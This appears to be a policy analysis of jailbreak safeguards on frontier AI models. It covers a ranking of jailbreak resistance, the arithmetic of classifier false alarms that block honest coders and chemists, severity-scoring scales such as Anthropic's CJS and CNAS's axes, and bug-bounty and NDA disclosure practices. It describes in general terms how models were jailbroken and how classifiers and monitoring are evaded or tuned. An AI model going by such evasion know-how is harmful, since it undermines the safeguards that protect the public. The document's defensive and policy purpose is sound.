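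Timm and colleagues think the two strong models held up because their developers had spent more than a year adding and improving layers of defence. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a layered system that July. FAR.AI reports in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that its testers found critical weaknesses in these early safeguards, on both Opus 4 and GPT-5, and worked with the companies to reduce them. This is fairly good evidence that repeated testing and repair can work, though with only two companies on each side, the study by Timm and colleagues can't rule out other explanations.

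Gleave also seems to have become more optimistic. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, introduces Gleave as someone who until recently doubted that effective defences were possible.

The study's counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because people who checked a sample of 600 answers found that the automated graders had missed about 24% of the real successes. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, which matters because disguises can make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues found that one technique cut Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so providers shouldn't rely on disguises making answers worse.

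### The minimum standard

FAR.AI published a minimum standard along with the ranking. To meet it, a provider needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop the listed techniques, alone or in easily discovered combinations, from reliably getting usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. The standard covers only common techniques that other companies' defences already stop, so a provider that fails can't easily argue that the problem is unsolved.

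Timm and colleagues recommend several ways to meet it:

- separate filters for requests and answers, which also take account of the earlier conversation
- monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals, which can reveal a harmful answer that the visible text disguises
- training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions
- tests of techniques in combination, since a model may resist each one separately

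A standard like this is needed. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's plain-language summary, suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts. The standard would also suit the bank from the earlier example, because a small customer can ask whether a model meets the minimum without employing its own testers.

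If many buyers did ask, providers would start training their models to pass. That is fine if the training makes the models resist the underlying techniques, but a model might learn to recognise only FAR.AI's particular versions of them. The group plans to revise the standard regularly and withholds details of what worked, which should help for a while.

### What a passed test shows

Passing one set of tests can mean little. FAR.AI also ran its attacks on two older models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and found no universal jailbreak in either. But UK AISI had broken GPT-5.5 in six hours that April, and more than half of Anthropic's automated attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded.

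For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's repairs after April may be part of the explanation. A more general reason is that FAR.AI used only attacks written in advance. Real attackers can adjust to a model's answers, but FAR.AI's testers did not, because doing so for 1,500 combinations would have cost too much. They also tested the models in ordinary chats, while Anthropic's automated attacker had 400 turns and could retry.

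Some jailbreaks could remain undiscovered even among fixed attacks. When 1,000 random tries produce no success, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. But FAR.AI's building blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The expert's 500 failures make such a high number less likely, though they weren't a random sample.

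In mid-July 2026, someone with FAR.AI's toolkit who used fixed attacks in a chat would probably have had to spend more than $14,200 to find a technique that reliably got Fable 5 to help with one of these five subjects. That cost would deter many people, including most of those who copy a method from a forum. The result is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would hold up against a well-funded team, or on subjects outside the test such as fraud, where providers usually put in less effort.

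A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because one working jailbreak proves that the weakness exists. Regulators can therefore trust tests much more to identify a badly protected model than to certify a safe one. Comparisons between models are also more reliable than absolute scores. Even if the $14,200 figure is wrong, the same attacks broke two models hundreds of times and never broke the other two.

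Any test result also applies only to the version tested. The software error in Anthropic's first trial was unrelated to the classifier's accuracy, but it still let answers through. Updates can also make a model worse. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A customer or regulator who relies on last year's test may be relying on results for a version that has since been replaced.

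### What it cost to repair Fable 5

Anthropic says the classifier it added to Fable 5 blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

This is a good result for a repair made in about two weeks, but the figure applies to only one technique. Nobody outside the company can tell from it how the classifier handles a variation that Amazon didn't try. Also, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, 100 blocked requests in a row might bring the account to Anthropic's attention, so the classifier works best alongside monitoring.

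The repair caused more false alarms for honest users during coding and debugging, but Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the increase. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic had already described the safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal" and expected some users to find them frustrating. Because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a programmer usually still gets an answer.

If the technique was as minor as Anthropic maintains, the company seems to have made a poor trade. It accepted more false alarms to block something hardly dangerous, and the main benefit was getting its product back on the market.

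Repairing jailbreaks can also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate and repair jailbreaks. The company acknowledges that this has harmed its relations with customers.

### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

If misuse is rare, most of the people blocked by even an excellent classifier will be innocent. An example shows why. Its figures are assumed, except the false-alarm rate, which is roughly the share of real traffic that Anthropic's January 2026 system flagged.

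Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, and one in 100,000 is a disguised request for something dangerous. That makes 100 harmful requests. Suppose too that the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. It then stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 50 of the requests it blocks is harmful. In general, the harmful share of blocked requests is

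pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the proportion of all requests that are harmful, d is the proportion of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of harmless requests that it blocks. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
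| Catches 99% instead of 95% | 99 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Wrongly blocks 0.005% instead of 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Harmful requests are ten times as common | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |

Catching more attacks barely changes the ratio. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but most of the blocked requests are still innocent.

For this reason a provider shouldn't close an account because of one flag, since in the example it would be wrong 98% of the time. Several flags are better evidence, but false alarms don't occur at random. If they did, a harmless user would get three of them in 100 requests only about once in 50,000 times. A chemist or a security tester may set off the same classifier every day. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than a separate classifier did. The false alarm rate can therefore be much higher than the 0.05% average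 for the professionals who have the best reasons to ask, which is an argument for giving them verified access.

Whether 5,000 blocked requests are too many depends on what the 95 could have done. Most people would probably accept blocking that many to prevent help with a biological weapon, but far fewer would accept it to prevent spam.

### The weakest provider

An attacker who gets a refusal from one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that overall safety therefore depends heavily on the least protected of the leading models people can access. By FAR.AI's prices, making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not stop someone who can get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58. If Grok and Gemini were as well protected as the other two models, the cheapest option would cost more than $14,200.

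If strict rules apply to only some providers, security professionals who are tired of false alarms may move to a provider that blocks less, and so may attackers. The stricter provider would then lose customers without preventing much harm.

This argument is strong when the weaker model can do the job, as it often can with simple malware, but it doesn't work for abilities that only the best model has. If Mythos can find and combine software flaws in a way that no other model can, an attacker can't get that ability by breaking Grok, and the safeguards on Fable 5 are worth having regardless of what other companies do.

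Such a lead doesn't last long, and the models that catch up may have published weights. UK AISI found in July 2026 that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

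Strong safeguards on a leading closed model therefore seem to keep its cyber abilities from the public for several months, after which people can find a similar model with weak safeguards. That delay can be valuable if defenders have early access and use the time to repair their software. It is less valuable against biological weapons, because there is no quick way to make a population less vulnerable to a new disease.

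For biology, developers of open models can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model has less dangerous knowledge to extract. UK AISI tested this on models that work with proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective without removing too much else. But the effect might not last if someone trains the model further.

The weak closed models are easier to fix because their developers can add classifiers to every copy at once, and the two strong providers have already shown that the listed attacks can be stopped. Regulators also have some leverage, since Google and SpaceXAI have both signed the safety chapter of the EU code of practice. The European Commission could reasonably start by asking them about FAR.AI's results.

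A provider may be able to catch up quickly. Grok 4.7, a later model, ranks third on the security company F5 Labs' separate index, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with a score of 93.31, against 98.00 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. F5 Labs uses a different method, so this doesn't prove that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's tests. Running the same 1,500 combinations on it would be a cheap way to find out.

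## How serious is a given jailbreak, and who should decide?

The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic later said that the industry had no agreed measure of jailbreak severity, so developers had no common standard for deciding what to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act.

Many of the rules proposed so far depend on a judgment of how serious a jailbreak is. A law could require companies to report only serious jailbreaks, a bank could ask for notice of serious ones, and Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant ones. In each case, somebody has to decide what "serious" or "significant" means.

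Severity can also affect whether a researcher gets paid. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring guide for an outside bounty programme, sets a pass mark of 70% on its tests for biological weapons and other subjects, and results below that don't qualify.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for using its strongest models in cyber defence. The scale covers only help with cyberattacks. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

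The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models do as well | Expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
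| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at handling language models. Capability gain is also lower when the output is inaccurate. If a jailbroken model lists 20 supposed vulnerabilities and only one is real, the attacker needs expertise to pick it out.

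The grader starts with capability gain, which has a maximum score of 4. If the score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the grader adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The grader may then raise the level but may not lower it. Grounds for raising it include:

- an output that is grave enough by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software
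- the lack of any fix in the near term
- a combination with other unrepaired jailbreaks that makes the risk much worse

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a basic attack on databases, is CJS-0 because it appears in common tutorials.

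Anthropic plans to respond to jailbreaks according to their severity. For the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the same behaviour can receive different scores at different times.

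Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large. If the technique worked only on that one vulnerability, it would have scored zero for breadth, but the grader could have raised the final level because so much software contained the flaw.

Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and the model finds the Log4Shell flaw. Every scanner already detects that flaw, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works on the first try.

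A severity level needs a date because the comparison behind it can change quickly. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a May 2026 report by the UK AISI that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. The Frontier Model Forum also expects some of today's advanced abilities to become routine in defence. If a provider delayed a repair, the jailbreak might score lower on a fresh assessment even though the provider's model was no safer. Published records should therefore include the severity level on the day the jailbreak report arrived.

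### Scoring the Amazon finding

The jailbreak that Amazon reported in June is a harder case, because the scores depend on whose account one believes.

| Axis | Anthropic's account | Officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero or close to it, since weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration | High, since the jailbreak gave access to the cyber abilities of Mythos |
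| Breadth | Low, since it unlocked one kind of borderline request | High, since it unlocked those abilities in full |
| Ease of weaponization | Unclear | Unclear |
| Discoverability | Low, if one trusted company found it and kept it confidential | Higher, if five other companies also found a workaround |

If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak added nothing, it rates CJS-0 regardless of its other scores, but it belongs much higher on the scale if the officials are right.

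The scale can't settle this dispute, but it does show that the most useful test would be to give Fable 5 and several weaker models the same code and instructions, then have experts compare the results. Anthropic made a comparison of this kind, but its announcement doesn't explain how. If its testers told the weaker models where to look, the comparison would overstate how capable those models are for an attacker starting from nothing. There is no evidence that this happened, but an outside assessor should check.

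The difference between a score of 0 and 1 matters most, because at 1 the other three axes start to count. In its first outline, on 30 June, Anthropic scored a jailbreak "low" for capability gain if weaker models could do the same things. Under the July draft, a grader has to decide whether "low" means 0.

The discoverability axis has a similar problem. A technique that is very easy to find should get the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential should get zero, but a technique can be both. The full score seems safer in that case, since the reporter's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding the technique.

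Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, quotes a defence of Amazon's prompts, according to which they worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. If so, the capability gain was probably small, but the jailbreak might also have been hard to repair, which is one ground for raising its level. The draft doesn't make clear whether a grader may raise the level of a jailbreak that scored zero for capability gain. The question probably wouldn't have arisen in this case, because Anthropic blocked the technique in about two weeks.

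### CNAS's four axes

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, four days before Anthropic's outline. It also has four axes:

- universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one subject, or many subjects
- depth: whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent
- unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is, from abilities already available elsewhere to severe harms otherwise out of reach
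- diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it

The two proposals have a lot in common, including the principle that a jailbreak matters less if it provides only what people can already get elsewhere. That principle suits Anthropic in the Amazon dispute, but a think tank had independently included it, which makes it more credible.

The main addition in CNAS's axes is depth. UK AISI developed its Fable 5 jailbreak for single exchanges and then extended it to long tasks within days. CNAS's axes would record this change directly, while Anthropic's scale would show it only if the grader reflected it in another score, such as capability gain. A separate axis seems worthwhile, because a model that works through many stages of an attack can replace much more of an attacker's labour than one that answers a single question. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez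 and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the data company Scale AI, similarly recommends testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, since attackers use it that way.

CNAS has no formula for combining its axes. CAISI and the NSA would weigh them to judge severity, and the government would then match its response to that assessment. This lets officials account for unusual cases, but two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify a recall.

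### What happened with software scores

Anthropic modelled its scale partly on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that CVSS gave the industry a common language but that organisations relied on it too much.

A CVSS score rates how bad a flaw could be in theory, but does not account for whether attackers are exploiting it or can reach the affected computer. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method based on the circumstances of each flaw.

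Anthropic's scale avoids some of these problems, because two of its axes measure how quickly attackers could start using a jailbreak. But none measures whether they have already started. A provider can look for signs of this in its usage records, so it would make sense to add active use to the grounds for raising a jailbreak's level.

A single score also leaves out what the model is connected to. In the earlier bank example, a jailbreak would be an embarrassment while the assistant only explains card fees, but the same jailbreak could be a disaster if the bank later let the assistant move money between accounts. The provider can't assess this for every customer, so the bank would have to adjust the score itself. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations won't, because few adjusted their CVSS scores.

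### Can a sum hide a grave but narrow jailbreak?

Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes. It helps experts do something terrible, but it works on only one vulnerability, takes great skill and is unknown to attackers. Another jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other axes. The second jailbreak gives attackers much less help, but its total score is 7, compared with 4 for the first.

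There is a reasonable argument for adding the scores anyway. Expected harm depends roughly on several factors multiplied together: how much a jailbreak adds to an attack (*g*), how many tasks it works on (*b*), how easily people can use it (*w*) and how many can obtain it (*d*). Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

log(*g* × *b* × *w* × *d*) = log *g* + log *b* + log *w* + log *d*

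If each extra point on an axis means its factor is several times larger, adding the points is equivalent to multiplying the factors. A capability gain of zero should therefore end the scoring, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attack does no extra harm however many people use it.

The argument works only if a point represents about the same multiple on every axis. Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic only in spirit, and there is no obvious way to compare a point for discoverability with a point for helping experts attack a power grid.

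The grader can correct a level that is too low by raising it, and Anthropic specifically allows this when a narrow technique produces a very dangerous output. But then the most serious cases depend on the grader's judgment. A fixed minimum would be more reliable. For example, any jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain could automatically be rated at least CJS-3.

### When another company's model is easy to break

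Capability gain is measured against what attackers can already use, including other models. This creates a problem if one company protects its model badly.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Suppose a jailbroken Grok can write a certain piece of malware, and someone then finds a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to write it too. Anthropic could argue that the new jailbreak gives the attacker no added capability, because the attacker could have used Grok. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, could make the same argument about Fable. Each company could then treat its own jailbreak as harmless, even though people could get the malware from either model.

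The draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" as existing tools but doesn't specify whether this includes a model that someone has to jailbreak first. It would be better to exclude jailbroken closed models, because their developers can repair them. A grader could still count what those models do for ordinary users.

Open-weight models are different because nobody can repair every copy. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers could get past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of tests. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes. If such a model can already do a task well, jailbreaking a closed model adds little to what an attacker can do.

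But a model that is willing to answer may not give a good answer. Oathout and colleagues tested models on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts and found that the leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. They recommend scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model provided. If an open model answers a request for a sophisticated attack with code that doesn't work, a jailbreak that gets working code from Fable 5 would still be a large gain for an attacker.

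### Would the scale work for biology?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend this kind of framework to other catastrophic risks. The general idea applies to biological weapons, since a jailbreak matters more if it gives people abilities they couldn't otherwise get, but several of the scores would be misleading there.

A broader jailbreak scores as more serious on Anthropic's scale because a hacker can do more damage by attacking many kinds of target. But a single disease could cause a catastrophe, so a jailbreak that helped with only one pathogen should not get a lower score for being narrow.

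Capability gain would also need a different definition. Anthropic gives the highest score to jailbreaks that help experts, but in biology, giving many novices the ability to make a weapon might be at least as dangerous as helping the few people who already know how.

Ease of weaponization measures how much effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into an attack. For malware, the model may do nearly all of this work. A biological weapon still requires materials, equipment and laboratory skills, so most of the difficulty may remain even when a prompt works on the first try. The grader also can't safely test whether the model's instructions for making one would work.

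In one of its biological tests, 0DIN avoids that last problem by checking the answer against a weighted list of expected content. The resulting score is easy to reproduce, but it measures how complete an answer looks rather than how much it helps an attacker. A detailed public checklist could also reveal which information matters most.

Outside testers already measure how often biological safeguards fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose biological benchmark covers 54 models, reports a 6.2% chance that a single attempt will break the safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026. Such rates help people compare safeguards, but they don't measure how dangerous any particular answer was. A biological severity scale would have to do that, probably with specialists grading answers confidentially.

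### The dispute over self-grading

Providers currently grade most jailbreaks of their models themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that providers often use rubrics researchers can't see, and that a jailbreak one company rates as most severe might hardly interest another. They also argue that companies have a reason to give low severity ratings, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attacks.

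Companies have an incentive to grade jailbreaks low, and it grows as more depends on the grade. If a CJS-4 could lead a government to withdraw a model, the difference between CJS-3 and CJS-4 would be worth a lot of money to the company. The rule against lowering a level wouldn't prevent bias, because the grader can score the axes low in the first place, and a zero for capability gain would be enough to keep the level down.

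The evidence that companies underrate severity is weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely mainly on their own experience, including that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings. Such disputes would also arise if testers overrated severity, which they have an incentive to do because a more serious finding can bring them more money or attention. A better test would be to have independent experts regrade a random sample of reports and compare their scores with the companies'.

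Providers can also run checks that outsiders can't. They can find out whether anyone has used a jailbreak, reproduce it on the exact version of the model, and see whether monitoring would have caught the user. Anthropic can compare a jailbroken Fable 5 with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to see how much of the model's ability the jailbreak unlocked. Fewer people also learn how a jailbreak works if the provider grades it in-house.

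But this is a better argument for involving providers in the grading than for letting them do it alone. Capability gain depends on what other companies' models can do, and an independent laboratory can test those models just as well as the provider can. The laboratory could score capability gain, while the provider supplied evidence from its records for the other axes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist in the relevant field to judge whether a jailbreak qualifies as high-severity. Ideally, researchers could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in published statistics. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside organisation to grade reports for all developers and publish how often jailbreaks occur,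 how serious they are and how long they take to fix.

A published rubric is a sensible place to start because it takes little work and lets researchers dispute particular scores. Appeals would do more to correct a biased score, but the experts hearing them would need access to dangerous material and enough time to examine it. Providers could limit appeals to jailbreaks that the researcher claims are CJS-3 or above, so that they would still handle most reports themselves.

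Under CNAS's proposal, CAISI and the NSA would assess severity. They can handle classified evidence, and they don't sell models. But a government may also be biased, especially if it has already taken a public position on a company, and outsiders can't check the assessments if the agencies keep their reasons secret. Government assessors would need a published rubric and an appeals process as much as company assessors do.

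Resilient Cyber is more concerned about who maintains the scale. It argues that people won't fully trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and suggests moving the work to an established security group such as OWASP, which is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's writer is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA, so companies would still have some influence, but no single provider would control the project.

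### What has happened since July

Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize self-grading but support Anthropic's scale, and have called on other developers to join the work. Anthropic has used similar language in its own reporting, for example when it said it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak in Fable 5.1.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria overlap with Anthropic's. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so its proposal could bring in OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named as a partner in its draft.

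Companies that adopt the same criteria may still apply them differently. The Forum could test this by having its members and some outside experts separately score the same 20 patched jailbreaks. If their scores differed widely, the rubric would need clearer definitions before a government used it to decide whether a model stayed on sale.

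## How long should a finding stay secret, and from whom?

Someone has to decide who may learn about a serious jailbreak and when. Suppose a researcher finds that disguising a request as role-play gets three companies' chatbots to help with malware. If she posts the method online immediately, criminals can copy it before any of the companies has a fix. If she tells only one company and promises to keep the method secret forever, the other two may stay vulnerable, and governments and customers won't know about the risk.

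She can also choose how much to reveal. An attacker can use the exact prompt, and perhaps the harmful answers, but would find it much harder to misuse the knowledge that a jailbreak worked, how serious it was and how long the repair took. That knowledge would still help a bank choose a provider or a regulator decide which company to question.

### Has publication led to misuse?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can design explosives and plan attacks. They also mention Russian criminals who used jailbreaks for hacking. Neither example shows where the techniques came from. The attackers might have copied published ones, bought them or worked them out themselves, so the examples are weak evidence that publication causes harm.

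There is better evidence that published techniques keep working. FAR.AI built its attacks mostly from public material, and they still broke two leading models. Criminals could presumably do the same.

After a jailbreak appears online, a provider could use its usage records to count how many accounts try it and how many succeed, and to see what they ask for. Doing this for a dozen jailbreaks would show whether most people who copy them are curious or dangerous.

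The case against secrecy has a similar gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't identify an attack that happened because a researcher had to keep quiet. Both sides argue mostly from how people are likely to behave.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI pay for

Both companies pay for universal jailbreaks in biology. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted researchers a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers running. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and Anthropic alone decides whether a jailbreak qualifies.

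In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. For an earlier model, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* asked for a single prompt that would get a fresh chat to answer five questions without triggering moderation.

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of that model. Its terms, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, are much looser than those for biology.

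| | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its classifiers | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biosafety challenge |
| Admission | By application | Anyone | By application |
| Top reward | $35,000 | None | $50,000 |
| NDA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publishing | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | Yes, once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing | The NDA covers all prompts, answers and findings |
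| Telling other companies | Only with Anthropic's consent | Yes | No clear permission |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes. The company had just lost its best public model for more than two weeks over a cyber jailbreak, so it needed to show that it took such reports seriously. Their explanation is plausible, but the programmes also cover different subjects. Defenders can use information about a hacking technique to repair their systems within days, while few people outside specialist laboratories have a good use for instructions about a pathogen.

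The biology programmes pay well but require confidentiality, while work through the cyber channel is unpaid but can be published. Someone who needs the money therefore has a reason to accept the stricter terms, but an academic whose career depends on publishing has a reason to avoid them.

### OpenAI's public bounties and the November increase

OpenAI's other programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks. In March 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The programme accepts prompt injections that hijack a victim's AI agent at least half the time and ways of evading an account ban, but not jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. Quinn reports on the technology site Digit that the programme pays up to $7,500.

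In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT normally earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

These higher rewards almost certainly don't cover jailbreaks. They are for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software, such as a bug that lets a stranger read someone's chats. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 bounty rules that a problem with the model's answers would earn nothing unless it also caused a security problem that someone could verify directly. The November announcement doesn't mention a change to that policy, and it would be odd for OpenAI to reverse it there without saying so. The top reward for a software flaw is now more than three times the top reward for a universal jailbreak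 in biology.

### Where everyone else can report

In January 2026, Anthropic had a form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, for universal jailbreaks about biological threats, and it didn't ask people to join a programme first. The May 2026 rules of its security bounty also gave an email address for jailbreaks of any kind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem in Anthropic's case when they argue that researchers who can't or won't join a biology bounty have nowhere safe to report what they find.

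The rules are less clear about what people may do after using these routes. For software flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, provided they wait for its written confirmation, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) even encourages a separate report to each affected company. But both documents exclude jailbreaks from their main rules, so someone who reports a jailbreak by email can't be sure of having the same freedom.

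At other companies, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the choice is worse:

- Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme and relies on reporting tools inside its products. The two writers tried them. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal complaint, but can't properly describe a method that works on many questions, and gets no promise of a response.
- Meta also excludes jailbreaks and problems with a model's answers.
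- SpaceXAI excludes "model issues" from its bounty and directs people to an email address. This is where Barton-Cooper sent the chemical-weapon report that drew only an automated reply.

One unanswered email doesn't show how SpaceXAI treats reports in general, but it was a serious report sent to the address the company recommends. An unverified post, *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, claims that Anthropic didn't reply to a message sent to its jailbreak address in 94 days, although other Anthropic channels did respond. Outsiders can't tell whether such cases are typical without a record of how many reports companies receive and answer.

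### Why companies want NDAs

Providers have a good argument for keeping a working jailbreak secret until they fix it, since an attacker who reads about it can use it at once. They also have three reasons to keep some details secret after the fix.

A repair rarely removes the whole weakness, so a detailed description of the old prompt gives attackers a place to start. The prompt may also work on another company's model or on an open-weight model that nobody can repair.

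The bounty also gives participants sensitive material. In Anthropic's program, they receive the test questions and may learn how the classifiers work. Some of the company's private trials cover safeguards it hasn't released, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. A company that couldn't rely on confidentiality might share less with its testers, which would make the tests less realistic.

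A successful test may produce dangerous information. If a model explains how to make a pathogen more harmful, fixing the model doesn't make the explanation safe to publish.

These are strong reasons to protect prompts, questions and answers, but poor reasons to hide that a jailbreak occurred or how long it lasted. Anthropic has published such facts without giving away the method. After its public contest in February 2025, for example, it announced how many people had succeeded and how much it had paid out.

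### What the NDAs hide

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs address a real danger, but argue that current ones protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they took part. A restriction with no time limit bars them from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without permission.

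The agreement also restricts researchers more than it restricts Anthropic. Anthropic can use, share and publish the programme's data indefinitely for its research and related purposes, but a researcher who finds a flaw needs consent to mention it to anyone outside. If the technique also works on Gemini, Anthropic can warn Google, but the researcher probably can't without consent.

Governments also depend on the company to tell them about findings. Anthropic has promised to report significant jailbreaks, but the promise leaves the choice to the company and covers only the US government. A bounty participant who thought the company had underrated a finding would have no clear right to show it to CAISI or UK AISI for a second opinion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to include exceptions for notifying governments and other affected developers.

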